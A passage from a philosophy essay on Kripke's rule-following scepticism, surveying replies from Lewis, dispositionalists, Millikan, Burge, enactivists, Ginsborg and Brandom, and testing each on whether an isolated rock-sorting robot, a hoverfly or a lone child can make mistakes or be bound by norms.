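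Another suggestion is that we should favour addition because it is the simpler hypothesis. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what the rule-follower meant. Besides, she doesn't discover what she means by looking for the simplest theory of her past behaviour.

David Lewis (1983) held a stronger version of this idea. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that when the facts about use leave several candidates open, a word stands for the most natural one. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because it involves doing one thing with small numbers *or* another with large ones. Nothing in the woman's head has to single out addition, because its greater naturalness helps settle what she means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following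 and Intentionality* (2022), critics reply that it is unclear what would make a mathematical function natural, and that Lewis gives the speaker little part in determining what she means. The idea seems more plausible for kinds of rock than for mathematical functions, because geologists already sort rocks by how they formed.

### Dispositions

Most philosophers who have tried to answer the sceptic have appealed to dispositions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, the woman was disposed to say 125 if asked for 68 + 57, even before anyone asked. Perhaps she meant addition because she had that disposition.

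This deals with quus as Kripke first defined it, but the sceptic can raise the finitude objection by defining a new function. "Skaddition" agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for her to add in her lifetime, and gives 5 for the rest. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had read the question. She has no disposition to give their sum, so all her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

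The error objection concerns people who make the same mistake every time. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1 to get 2, and answers 28. We want to say that she means addition and does it badly. But on the dispositional theory, she means whatever function her answers fit. That function is addition without carrying, so 28 is the correct answer to the question as she understands it, and she has made no mistake. Counting only her good dispositions doesn't help, because we can't tell which those are until we know what she means.

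Kripke thought that almost all objections to the dispositional account were versions of a more general one. The general objection is that a speaker's dispositions determine what she *will* say, whereas what she means should determine what she *ought* to say.

### The robot's circuits

Opening up the robot to see which rule it follows may not free it from these problems. Suppose its sensor grades each rock from 0 to 10 for how strongly layered it is, and a circuit writes "S" for any reading of 5 or more. A contact has corroded, which adds 2 to every reading on cold days. Today is cold, so the sensor gives the dark rock a 6 when it should give it a 4, and the robot writes "S".

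One description gives the circuit a threshold of 5 and a fault. Another gives it a threshold of 5 on warm days and 3 on cold days, and no fault. Both descriptions have the same current flowing through the same wires, and both predict every mark in the log. The second looks contrived, as quaddition does, but nothing in the wiring shows that the corroded contact is damage.

Kripke thought that the designer's intentions settle what counts as a malfunction in a machine. If an engineer built a machine that relied on its gears slipping, it would be working properly for him when they slipped, even if it seemed broken to everyone else. The robot's designer could likewise check the drawings and say that the contact is faulty. But then the standard comes from people, and they must have meant something by their drawings, which is what the sceptic doubts. A duplicate of the robot that formed by chance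 would also have no drawings to set a standard.

The chance duplicate's own history seems to supply the wrong standard for its mistakes. Suppose a mark is mistaken if it departs from what the robot usually does. If the contact corroded in the first year and the robot runs for ten, most of its cold-day marks come from the corroded circuit, so the cold-day marks it made before the corrosion would count as the mistakes.

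Self-correction looks more convincing. On the next warm day the robot measures the dark rock again, gets 4, and strikes out the "S". Meredith Williams, whom Kusch quotes in *Normativity and Community*, argues that if someone has always been alone, we can't tell whether they are correcting a mistake, changing the rule, or making an exception that the rule allowed. She is right that the behaviour fits all three descriptions, but her point is about what an observer could tell. It shows that there is no difference between the three only if Kripke's sceptic has already shown that there is nothing further to know.

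Or the robot might use the rocks. It builds a roof from its S rocks, including the dark one, and the roof leaks. The leak doesn't clearly show that the mark was wrong, since the dark rock may be an S rock and S rocks may not always keep the rain out. A circuit and a leak don't by themselves supply a standard for whether the mark is correct. Ruth Millikan would look for that standard in evolutionary history, and Hannah Ginsborg would look for it in a primitive sense of going on as one ought.

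Lewis's answer does better. If some classes of rock are objectively more natural than others, then "layered rock" is a better candidate for what "S" stands for than "layered rock, or slightly layered rock on a cold day". The robot's mark for the dark rock would then be a mistake even if nobody ever found out, and the same would be true for the chance duplicate. Naturalness may not decide between every pair of candidates, but it only has to rule out enough of them for some of the robot's marks to be wrong.

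### Kripke on one person alone

Kripke calls a solution "straight" if it finds the fact that the sceptic asked for. He calls Wittgenstein's solution "sceptical" because Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, concedes that there is no such fact and denies that we ever needed one. Kripke calls the conclusion that words mean nothing "insane and intolerable". If it were true, the sceptic's own words would mean nothing either.

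On the sceptical solution, we ask when people may say that Jones means addition by "plus" and why saying so is useful, rather than what would make it true. They may say so when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough and his wrong answers are not bizarre, as 5 would be for 68 + 57. Saying so is useful because people rely on one another. Kripke imagines a customer who hands the grocer a slip for five red apples. If the grocer counts as she does, she gets what she wanted and can deal with him again. People mostly agree in how they follow rules, and nothing deeper explains why they do.

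If we consider someone without reference to any community, we can say only that she is entitled to follow her rule in whatever way she feels inclined to. There are no circumstances in which we could say that she was inclined to answer 125 but should have answered 5, or the other way round, so she fails the error test. Kripke concludes that if we consider one person in isolation, the notion of a rule that guides her "can have no substantive content".

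On Kripke's account, someone on a desert island can still follow rules. He says his conclusion applies to an individual "considered in isolation (whether or not he is physically isolated)". When we say that Crusoe follows rules, we treat him as one of us and test him as we test each other, and he may well pass. So Kripke could allow that the robot has made a mistake about the dark rock, provided we judge its marks by comparison with our own. Kusch finds this incoherent, because our ordinary tests include asking people to explain themselves. Kripke's approach also gives the robot only an observer's yardstick, which is not enough for the binding test.

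The sceptical argument does not show that the rest of us, including Jones, have some fact that a lone mind lacks. But Jones has neighbours who can correct him, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to create a difference between following a rule correctly and making a mistake.

The solution may not even be coherent. Wright (1984) doubts that it is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for this doubt, due mainly to Paul Boghossian. The solution relies on rules for when people may say that Jones means addition. Suppose someone suggests that the community has been following a different rule, which allows people to say this when Jones agrees with them up to 2100 and when he disagrees with them after that. If some fact excludes this, the sceptic was wrong to say that there are no such facts. If no fact does, the rules that were supposed to replace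 facts about meaning are themselves indeterminate. This is a good reason to re-examine the premises that led to the sceptical argument.

### Better dispositions

Simon Blackburn thinks that the finitude objection underestimates how much dispositions can cover. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, the woman could be disposed to give the right sum for numbers that she will never reach.

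Boghossian replies that the cases differ. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri just as it is. To imagine the woman adding the longest numbers, we might have to give her a brain the size of the universe, and what she would do with it has little to do with her. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion. Kripke had similarly argued that nobody knows what would happen to a person whose head had been stuffed with extra brain. She might go mad, or start to quadd. If we stipulate that she would still carry out her intentions about "plus", we assume what we were trying to explain.

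More recently, Jared Warren has argued that a person's simple dispositions to add single digits, to carry, and to move one column to the left combine into a complex disposition to add that has no upper limit. To allow for error, he counts only the answers that she would give in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, when she is not drunk, exhausted or breathing strange chemicals, and that survive repeated checking, so an occasional slip counts as a mistake. Smith remains a difficulty for this proposal if she forgets to carry when she is sober and gets 28 again every time she checks.

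Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object that a speaker could meet all of Warren's conditions but still mean some quus-like function and answer wrongly every time. Warren can fairly reply that this assumes his theory is false, since on his view to have the disposition is to mean addition. Andrea Guardo's objection, as Reiland (2024) reports it in *Rule-Following II*, is harder to answer. The woman has many dispositions, including some to give answers that we call mistakes, and Guardo asks why the ones Warren selects should be privileged over the whole set in determining what she means.

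Warren defines normal situations as those in which nothing interferes with the proper working of the system. For the robot on a plain that is cold for half the year, someone has to say whether the corroded contact interferes with the circuit or is part of it.

### Meaning as a basic fact

Perhaps the woman simply meant addition, and this fact does not consist in any other fact. Kripke called this suggestion "desperate". He thought it left the state of meaning addition completely mysterious, because a finite mind would somehow have to contain the answers to infinitely many sums, and she would have to know that she was in this state without working it out.

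Wright argues that this generality is ordinary. Suppose a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. His intention covers an unlimited number of possible trespassers, and he hasn't thought about any of them individually, but nobody finds this mysterious. It is harder to explain how people know what they intend or mean without observing themselves, though Wright has tried. But as Colin McGinn says, we shouldn't doubt that something exists just because we lack a theory of it.

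John McDowell reaches a similar conclusion from Wittgenstein's remark that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. The sceptic assumes that whatever is in the woman's mind must be interpreted before it can fit one answer rather than another. If she can grasp a rule without interpreting it, the regress never starts. McDowell thinks she acquires this ability by being brought up in a custom, so his reply does not extend to a wolf child, but McGinn thinks a solitary person could have the ability.

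If meaning is basic, the sceptic has not ruled out that the robot means something by "S", but nobody has shown that it does. A defender of the robot would still have to explain why it is more like the woman than like a thermostat, which also responds to its surroundings in a regular way.

### Correctness without obligation

Kripke's most general objection to dispositional accounts of meaning was that dispositions determine only what people will do, whereas meaning should determine what they ought to do. This objection assumes that if an answer is correct, the speaker ought in some sense to give it. Leading critics of that assumption include Anandi Hattiangadi and, in a joint 2009 paper, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss.

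Hattiangadi distinguishes between meeting a standard and being obliged to meet it. A suitcase that weighs 20 kilos meets an airline's limit of 23, but whether someone ought to pack within that limit depends on whether they are flying. The same distinction applies to words. A liar who tells a colour-blind friend that a red jumper is green may be doing something wrong, but she hasn't misunderstood "green", since her lie relies on the word meaning green.

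Glüer and Wikforss also argue that thoughts can't get their content from rules. To follow a rule about what to believe, a thinker would need some idea of what the rule requires in the case at hand, and that idea already has content. If it got its content from another rule, she would need another idea to follow that one, and so on. Reiland makes a related point about intentional action. People usually use words on purpose, so a theory of what their words mean has to explain how the meaning guides them. But nobody can do anything on purpose without already representing the world, so not all representing can be guided by rules. Reiland concludes that Kripke's arguments about guidance count against many accounts of linguistic meaning but leave some accounts of mental content, including Lewis's, more or less unaffected.

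If the critics are right, Kripke loses the objection he thought most important but keeps the other two. The finitude objection is that the rule-follower's dispositions don't settle which answers are correct, and the error objection is that they settle it wrongly. Neither is about what anyone ought to do. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a theory of meaning must at least imply that 125 is a correct answer to 68 + 57 and 5 is an incorrect one.

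On the critics' account, the robot can therefore pass the error test without passing the binding test. Suppose that Lewis is right, that "S" stands for strongly layered rocks, and that the dark rock isn't one. The robot's mark is then false, whatever the robot thinks. So far, this is like the bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy. The mark falls short of a standard, but that does not show that the robot has any obligation to meet it.

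The error test is harder to pass for those who think that correctness implies an "ought". On their view, whatever makes the mark incorrect must also make it true that the robot ought not to have written it, and it is hard to see how the naturalness of a class of rocks could do that.

Paul Horwich suggests that the "ought" might come from somewhere other than meaning. We accept general principles, such as that one ought to believe what is true. Since 68 + 57 is 125, this principle implies that one ought to believe it, and the meaning of "plus" doesn't need to include an obligation. The same principle would imply that the robot ought to strike out its mark, if the principle applies to the robot. Nobody thinks it applies to a bathroom scale, and the fact that a mark can be false does not by itself make it apply to the robot.

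## Norms from biological function, perception and the sense of going on rightly

Kripke's sceptic asked what could make an answer wrong if it was the answer the speaker was disposed to give. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, replies that people who mean to follow a rule have following it as a purpose, and go wrong when they fail to achieve it. They can't always have stated the purpose to themselves, because a statement needs interpreting just as a rule does. Some purposes must therefore be unexpressed, and Millikan thinks these are biological, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood. Hearts also thump, but their purpose is to pump because animals with hearts survived and bred as a result of the pumping.

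If Millikan is right, a creature can be subject to a norm that no other creature has ever held it to. Other philosophers have looked for such norms in perception, in an organism's need to keep itself alive, or in a learner's sense that a step fits the ones before it.

### The hoverfly's rule

Male hoverflies of many species spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. They react so readily that they also chase pebbles and distant birds. To chase a target, a male turns away from it and accelerates in a straight line that should cross its path, rather than turning towards it and following.

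The biologists Collett and Land, whose work Millikan uses, found the rule that his turns obey. A male first sees a female when she is about 0.7 metres away. She cruises at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at about 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Because these figures hardly vary, the movement of her image across his retina is enough to set his course:

turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

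The angle is how far the image lies from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and the angular velocity is in degrees per second. If the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, then 60 − 10 is 50, and 50 − 180 is −130. He turns through 130°, and the minus sign gives the direction.

The fly turns by an inherited mechanism, probably without calculating any of this. His ancestors caught females when their turns obeyed the rule, and so passed the mechanism on. Millikan concludes that obeying the rule is a biological purpose of the mechanism and of the fly. A blind male still has this purpose, although he has no disposition to obey the rule. If a gust of wind blows a male round to the right heading, his turn agrees with the rule, but he hasn't followed it, because his ancestors did not succeed that way.

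Obeying the rule about retinal images is a means of obeying another rule: "If you see a female, catch it." A male who chases a bird obeys the first rule but fails to obey the second. Obeying the second rule is still his purpose, even if he fails most of the time. Similarly, the purpose of a sperm's tail is to propel the sperm to an egg, although very few sperm ever reach one.

### Quoverflies and the answer to Kripke

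Millikan constructs a rule for the fly that resembles quaddition. Suppose no female's image ever happened to move clockwise across a male's retina at between 500° and 510° per second. The "quoverfly" rule is to turn in the usual way except at those speeds, and then to stay put. Every successful chase in the history of the species fits both this rule and the usual rule.

She replies that the exception did nothing to help males catch females, so we can leave it out of the explanation, just as we can leave out a coat's red colour when explaining how its fur lining keeps the owner warm. Even if every normal male had a blind spot for those speeds, and so was disposed to stay put, staying put would not have helped his ancestors to breed. He would therefore be failing to follow the ordinary rule rather than obeying the quoverfly rule.

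This answers two of Kripke's objections to dispositions, at least for the fly. The fly's purpose covers speeds no fly has ever encountered, and a disposition the whole species shares can still be a failing. But the answer works only if the exception is a real complication, not just one that takes more words to describe. Millikan admits that she is assuming a difference between natural and artificial kinds, and she does not defend it. Lewis makes much the same assumption, so anyone who rejects his solution for that reason should be wary of hers.

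Hoverflies are born with their rule, whereas people learn to add. To explain how a learned rule can be a biological purpose, Millikan describes how rats learn about food. If a rat becomes ill within a few hours of eating soap, it will never again eat anything that tastes of soap. Avoiding that taste is now one of its biological purposes, even if no rat ever ate soap before, because the rat has inherited a mechanism for avoiding whatever taste came before an illness. She thinks people similarly inherit general mechanisms for forming concepts, and these give someone with ordinary training in arithmetic the purpose of adding. Smith, who always forgets to carry, had the same kind of brain and the same lessons as her classmates, so she means what they mean by "plus", and her answer of 28 to 19 + 19 is wrong.

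The explanation is much less complete for Smith than for the fly. We know which of the fly's turns led to mating, but Millikan leaves it to psychologists to discover what the human mechanisms are and how they lead from a few sums to addition. Kripke also wanted something in the speaker's mind that would justify answering 125, and Millikan doesn't look for it. The fact she offers about what people mean is mostly a fact about the past.

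### The frog and the black dot

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies but can also be lead pellets. Whether a pellet has fooled the frog depends on whether the signal in its brain stands for a fly, food, or just a moving black dot. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines the indeterminacy problem as allowing several contents where science and common sense allow only one. Selection history seems to have this problem, because the dots that frogs did well by responding to were also flies and food.

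Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that the frog's prey-catching system has the function of feeding it. In the past the system did this only when there was food where the signal indicated, so for Millikan the signal means that frog food is there, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system evolved to detect. A frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious, so on her view the signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there. The frog is then right about the pellet, though a frog with brain damage is wrong when it snaps at an experimenter's hand.

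Neander also objects that Millikan's theory makes the content of a frog's signal too specific. An infected fly doesn't help the frog, so on Millikan's theory the signal should mean "food that is not infected". Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the frog's eyes received some information about infection, and they don't.

Paul Pietroski's objection points to a consequence of Millikan's theory that is harder to accept. He imagines creatures called kimu, some of which acquire, by mutation, a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state and climb a hill every morning to see something red. As a result they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the brain state means that there are no snorf about, although the kimu might not recognise a snorf if they met one and would follow a red flag into a crowd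 of them. Millikan accepts this result. Carolyn Price, who defends Millikan, adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red, but the kimu seem to climb in order to see red.

The frog can still make mistakes. If an experimenter's hand sets off the signal, the signal is false whether it means "food" or "small, dark and moving". The theories disagree about whether some signals are false, but they agree on enough cases for the frog to pass the error test.

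### A duplicate with no past

In a 1987 passage that Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*, Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman would not mean anything by the sounds he made, since he had no past in which to learn what they meant.

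On Millikan's theory, Swampman's heart has no function and his thoughts are not about anything, because he has no ancestors. Many people find this incredible. Millikan replies that crediting Swampman with thoughts is a mistake, though perhaps a natural one, like supposing in 1700 that there could be water without H₂O. She holds that the nature of thought is hidden in its history, as the nature of water was hidden in its structure. David Papineau replies instead that the theory describes what thoughts are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter whether a merely possible Swampman would have them.

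The comparison with water is not entirely convincing. Water's structure explains how it behaves now, such as why it boils when it does. Davidson's present behavior depends on his present brain, and Swampman has one just like it. Davidson's history explains how he came to have that brain, which may be why people find that history easy to ignore.

The duplicate of the isolated robot that formed by chance is in the same position as Swampman. Millikan allows that new things can get their functions from whatever produced them, so the original robot might have purposes that derive from those of its engineers. Whether training a machine gives it functions is a separate matter. If the original has such purposes, its corroded contact is a fault, and its "S" for the dark rock on a cold day is a mistake. The same contact in the duplicate passes the same current but is not a fault, because nothing in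 the duplicate has a function. On Millikan's theory, the duplicate therefore cannot be wrong about its rocks, as it could be on Lewis's.

### Whether a function binds its bearer

Philosophers who explain content by biological function often call functions "normative", but they mean only that something with a function can malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they may all agree that no "ought" follows from a function without further premises. If Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin and can't do it, the gland is defective, but neither Joe nor his gland has neglected a duty. Unlike the bathroom scale, the gland has its function whether or not anyone wants what it produces, but this doesn't change the result of the binding test.

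Millikan herself observes that achieving a biological purpose can be bad for the animal. If a rat eats corn and then happens to catch an infection, it acquires the purpose of avoiding corn, even if corn is the only food it can find. By avoiding corn, the rat does what its mechanism is for, but it would be strange to conclude that it ought to starve.

Millikan has a better reply in the case of people. She argues that our ordinary intentions must be biological purposes, because otherwise our system of beliefs and desires would be an accidental by-product. On this view, someone who gets a sum wrong has failed at something they were trying to do. Millikan describes aiming to speak the truth as setting "a standard for oneself".

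But people can reject their own biological purposes. A couple who use contraception frustrate one of the purposes of sex, usually without feeling that they have made a mistake. On Millikan's view, their intention to avoid a pregnancy is also a biological purpose. We can learn from selection history that they have both purposes, but not which one should give way. Her theory passes the error test for any creature with a suitable past, but it does no better on the binding test than von Wright's advice to someone who wants a habitable hut.

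### Perception without language

Tyler Burge, who devised the example of the patient with arthritis, argues in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that some standards of correctness come with perception itself. He does not count a thermostat's response to heat, or a plant's turning towards the light, as perception. One sign of perception is what psychologists call constancy. When a friend walks towards you, her image on your retina grows, but she doesn't appear to grow. Your visual system distinguishes her size from that of the image, and it can get her size wrong.

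The *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) sets out the view that a representation by its nature has conditions for being correct. If an animal sees a rock as one metre away, its perceptual state is accurate if the rock is one metre away and inaccurate otherwise. The animal doesn't need to know this. Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge* summarises the book as saying that an animal can represent a rock without language or any idea of what makes something a rock, as long as it stands in the right causal relation to the rock. An animal can therefore get things wrong without belonging to a community, and long before it could understand a correction.

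Burge rejects Millikan's attempt to explain representation by biological function because he thinks being accurate is different from being useful. A rabbit that takes a shadow for a hawk and bolts has misperceived the shadow, but a rabbit that bolts too often is likely to outlive one that waits to be sure. Vicente examines three of Burge's arguments on this point and finds none of them convincing. A defender of functions could reply that eyes have usually helped animals by showing them what was there. The rabbit's eyes would then have failed at their function, even though its habit of bolting served its purpose.

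Burge also relies on the science of perception. Psychologists explain what animals do by attributing accurate and inaccurate states to them, and he thinks these explanations need such states. Springle argues in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* that this fails to show that perceptual states have accuracy conditions by nature, though it may support some other view of representation. This objection is serious for Burge because scientists' need to describe a state as accurate might show only that the description is useful.

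If he is right, perception clearly passes the error test. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The lines can look different from how they are without anyone else being present. The isolated robot might likewise see the dark rock as paler than it is, if its sensors can separate the colour of a rock from the light falling on it. That would be an error about the rock's colour, and would leave open whether a rock of that colour is an S rock.

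The chance duplicate is a problem for Burge too, though a smaller one than for Millikan. Burge holds that what a perceptual state represents depends on causal relations between creatures and their surroundings, and a newly formed duplicate has not yet had any.

Burge does call standards of accuracy norms. They are natural norms, which Vicente reports hold regardless of any individual's attitude towards them. They can therefore apply to a creature on its own, but for the same reason they fail the binding test. A toad that misjudges a distance falls short of a standard that it has not accepted and could not try to meet, so we can say that it saw badly but not that it should have been more careful.

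### Staying alive

Perhaps a norm has more authority over a creature that suffers when it violates the norm. According to the enactive approach, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and others developed, living things set norms for themselves by keeping themselves in existence. A cell makes its own membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that make it. Some conditions allow this to continue and others end it, so things can go well or badly for the cell whether or not anyone is watching. In one of Varela's examples, bacteria swim towards sugar, which is significant as food only because there are organisms that feed on it.

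Swampman is no problem for this approach, because he has to eat and breathe, and some things are bad for him from the moment he forms. Some philosophers of biological function have moved in the same direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea holds that a part can acquire a function by having helped the system that contains it to survive, so Swampman would have functions after a while. Gualtiero Piccinini explains functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, including survival and reproduction, so functions on his account also depend much less on history.

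Survival alone is a crude standard, however, because every creature meets it until it dies. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore argued in 2005 that an organism must also be able to regulate itself in response to nearing the limits of what it can survive. On this view, a hungry bacterium that swims towards food is doing better than one that drifts, though both are alive.

Mark Bickhard, who holds a similar view, points out that a bacterium will also swim towards saccharin, which does not feed it. The swimming fails from the bacterium's own point of view, since it needed energy and got none. It is less clear that the bacterium has *misrepresented* anything. It may just have done something useless, like a person who walks to a closed shop without any belief about its opening hours. Conversely, the rabbit's bolting from a shadow can be good policy for staying alive even though the shadow was not a hawk.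 Self-maintenance therefore accounts for the difference between success and failure, but explaining the difference between true and false may require a theory like Burge's or Millikan's.

A standard based on self-maintenance does better on the binding test than either alternative. When the robot gave up on its shelter, it lost its reason for marking rocks carefully. An organism can't give up maintaining itself in the same way, because it would soon cease to exist. The standard also belongs to the organism, not to an engineer or a visiting geologist.

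Still, the fact that a creature will die unless it eats does not entail that it ought to eat. We would also have to assume that it ought to stay alive. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, and nobody thinks it has an obligation to burn. Enactivists can reply that a flame doesn't regulate itself, but this only makes it a simpler system, and it is hard to see why complexity should produce an obligation. Organisms also don't always aim at survival. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver to spawn and then die. A hunger striker refuses food for the sake of something else, and even if she is wrong to do so, she may understand perfectly well what her body needs.

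### What comes next after 40

Hunger strikers can reject a norm because they have some view of what they are doing. None of the accounts so far requires the creature to have such a view. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg 2011) describes what may be the simplest view of this kind.

A child learns to recite "2, 4, 6, 8" by copying adults. Nobody has told her to add two each time, and she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" When she gets to 40, she says "42". If asked whether she should have said "43" instead, she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg thinks we should take this at face value, as showing that the child believes she ought to say "42" given the numbers she has already said, without basing that belief on a rule she has grasped. Ginsborg calls this "primitive normativity".

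A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees something green. Its training and an inborn tendency to go on in one way rather than another together explain this. Ginsborg explains the child's "42" in the same way. The child also has an attitude to what she is doing that the parrot lacks, a sense that 42 fits, but this sense doesn't cause her to say it. Ginsborg argues that it helps to explain how children acquire concepts. Sorting green things into a box can teach a child what green is if the things seem to her to belong together. It could not teach her if she had to know what green is first, and it would not if she sorted like a parrot.

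Kripke assumed that the woman who answers 125 must show that she meant addition before she can claim that she ought to say 125. Ginsborg reverses this order by treating 125 as the appropriate answer given the woman's earlier sums, whatever the woman meant. On her view, to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum and, in giving it, to take it to be appropriate in this primitive sense.

Suppose the woman forgets to carry and says "115". That isn't what she was disposed to regard as appropriate, so Ginsborg can say that the woman made a mistake, even if 115 seemed right to her at the time. This restores some of the gap between being right and seeming right, because how an answer seems on one occasion can differ from how the speaker is disposed to find it. But if 28 always strikes Smith as fitting, there is no such gap in her case, since 28 is what she is disposed to regard as appropriate.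 Ginsborg assumes for the purposes of the paper that the error objection has an answer, and it would have to come from a better theory of dispositions.

Ginsborg does recognise another way of going wrong. Someone who means quaddition without realising it, and who answers "5", is correct given what he means. But his answer isn't appropriate in the primitive sense, because 125 is the answer that fits the sums he has done so far. Similarly, a child who goes on from 40 to 43 is not going on as she ought, however right it feels to her. When asked why the ordinary child's sense of what fits should count for more, Ginsborg appeals to an intuition we all share, that 42 fits and 43 does not. She doesn't think the possibility of someone with a different intuition should shake our confidence in it.

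Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, questions whether she avoids the sceptic's regress. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* argues that we have no motive to prefer her account to views like McDowell's, which don't try to reduce meaning to anything simpler.

The appeal to intuition is a particular problem for a lone learner. Ginsborg mentions children who learn arithmetic with wooden rods and can see that the ten-unit rod comes after the two, four, six and eight. Suppose that a child who has always been alone lays out sticks in the same way, and the nine-unit stick always feels to her like the right one to put next. If she is wrong only because ten strikes the rest of us as fitting, we are judging her by our own standard, as Kripke judges Crusoe. If she is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, she passes the error test by herself, but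 then we need to know what makes her wrong, and Ginsborg offers nothing more basic than the intuition. Ginsborg's account allows a lone learner to make slips, but it doesn't explain how the learner's whole way of going on could be mistaken.

Primitive normativity does better on the binding test than a function or a standard of accuracy, because the child herself thinks that she ought to say "42". But people can wrongly think someone is bound, as Ben did when he pressed Anna to repay a loan he never made, and the child could make the same mistake about herself. Ginsborg also intends a thin "ought", which does not imply that the child has a reason to say "42". The robot may pause over the dark rock as a child would, or it may only be like a parrot that responds slowly, so its pausing is not enough to show that the rock strikes it as belonging with the others.

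### Norms without standing

Selection history and perception pass the error test for creatures with the right kind of past. Self-maintenance passes it for actions that fail, and primitive normativity passes it for slips. None of them clearly passes the binding test. Self-maintenance and primitive normativity come closer, because the first connects the norm to the creature's own life and the second connects it to the creature's own view of what it is doing.

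None of these norms passes the standing test either. A hoverfly that has chased a bird by mistake can't commit to being more careful. Even the child who insists on "42" need not hold anyone else to it. Ginsborg says that if another child goes on with "43", the first must deny that 43 fits, but she need not think the other has made a mistake. She might think the other child is saying numbers at random.

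Defenders of these accounts can fairly reply that the accounts were meant to explain norms, not standing. If nothing could be correct or incorrect for a creature that can't hold others to account, frogs and newborn babies would never get anything wrong, and the animal illusions that psychologists study would not exist. Holding others to account also seems to depend on getting things right in some simpler way. To correct a neighbour's sum, I have to see what she wrote, and I may misread it. If my misreading were an error only because somebody else could correct me, that person would have to read correctly too.

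Millikan makes a related point with the game of jackstraws, in which players try to lift one straw from a pile without moving the rest. The players may have to agree on the rules, but whether a straw moved does not depend on their agreement. She thinks truth is similar, because someone who speaks the community's language perfectly can still say something false.

Someone who holds the social view could accept these claims about frogs and straws and still decline to call any of it normative. They might say that the frog's signal is false but the frog has broken no obligation, and obligations are what they wanted to explain. This is partly a disagreement about the word "norm". But the accounts in this section don't explain obligation, and a creature that can get things wrong may need to do something more, or have something done to it, before it is answerable for getting them right.

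## Whether a mind can bind itself

A creature might become answerable by committing itself. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat becomes obliged to feed it just by promising. Immanuel Kant, as Brandom reads him, thought that people do something similar whenever they judge or act. If so, a lone mind might be able to bind itself by its own authority, without needing anyone else's.

### Judging as taking responsibility

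In *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back*, Brandom (2014) reads Kant as holding that judgements and intentional actions differ from the responses of merely natural creatures in that we are responsible for them. Someone who judges that a coin is copper has taken on a task. She has to accept what follows from her judgement, such as that the coin would melt at about 1,085 °C. She also has to give up any belief that conflicts with it, such as that the coin won't conduct electricity, and she should have reasons for it. Kant calls the rules that determine what she has taken on "concepts".

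This responsibility also separates one mind from another, since a self, on this view, is whatever has to answer for a single set of commitments. If Anna says that the coin is copper and Ben says that it doesn't conduct electricity, they disagree, but neither has contradicted themselves. If Anna says both, she has to withdraw one.

In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, Brandom (1999) contrasts Kant with Descartes. Descartes asked whether we grasp our concepts clearly and distinctly, while Kant asked what makes them binding on us. Descartes had a rule for assent, but he attributed its authority to the natural light and to God. Kant needed another explanation of how a rule can oblige anyone.

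### The autonomy model

The traditional explanation of obligation was that a superior had commanded the act. *A Spirit of Trust* (Brandom, 2015) presents the history of this idea mostly as a series of difficulties. Pufendorf held that a superior needs just grounds for commanding, as well as the power to punish. Leibniz objected in 1706 that this made the theory circular, because if every obligation comes from a superior's command, the superior's right to command would also have to come from a command. Pufendorf also thought nothing could restrain the inward liberty of a person who acknowledged no superior, which would mean that a lone mind could have no obligations.

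Jean-Jacques Rousseau suggested a way out when he wrote that "obedience to a law one has prescribed for oneself is freedom". If the same person commands and obeys, nobody has to explain what puts one above the other. Kant turned Rousseau's definition of freedom into a test for obligation: a rule obliges someone only if she acknowledges it as binding on her. Gravity can pull on a stone, and a robber with a gun can make someone hand over her wallet, but neither creates an obligation. On this view, freedom includes the ability to take on obligations. Someone who turns eighteen becomes freer in this sense when she can sign a lease, even though the lease will oblige her to pay rent every month.

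Brandom points out that Kant's model leaves out other people. Earlier writers such as Hugo Grotius thought people needed obligations to live together without constant conflict, and Rousseau thought they could be free only in a certain kind of society. Kant gives both roles to one person, which is why his model looks promising for a solitary mind.

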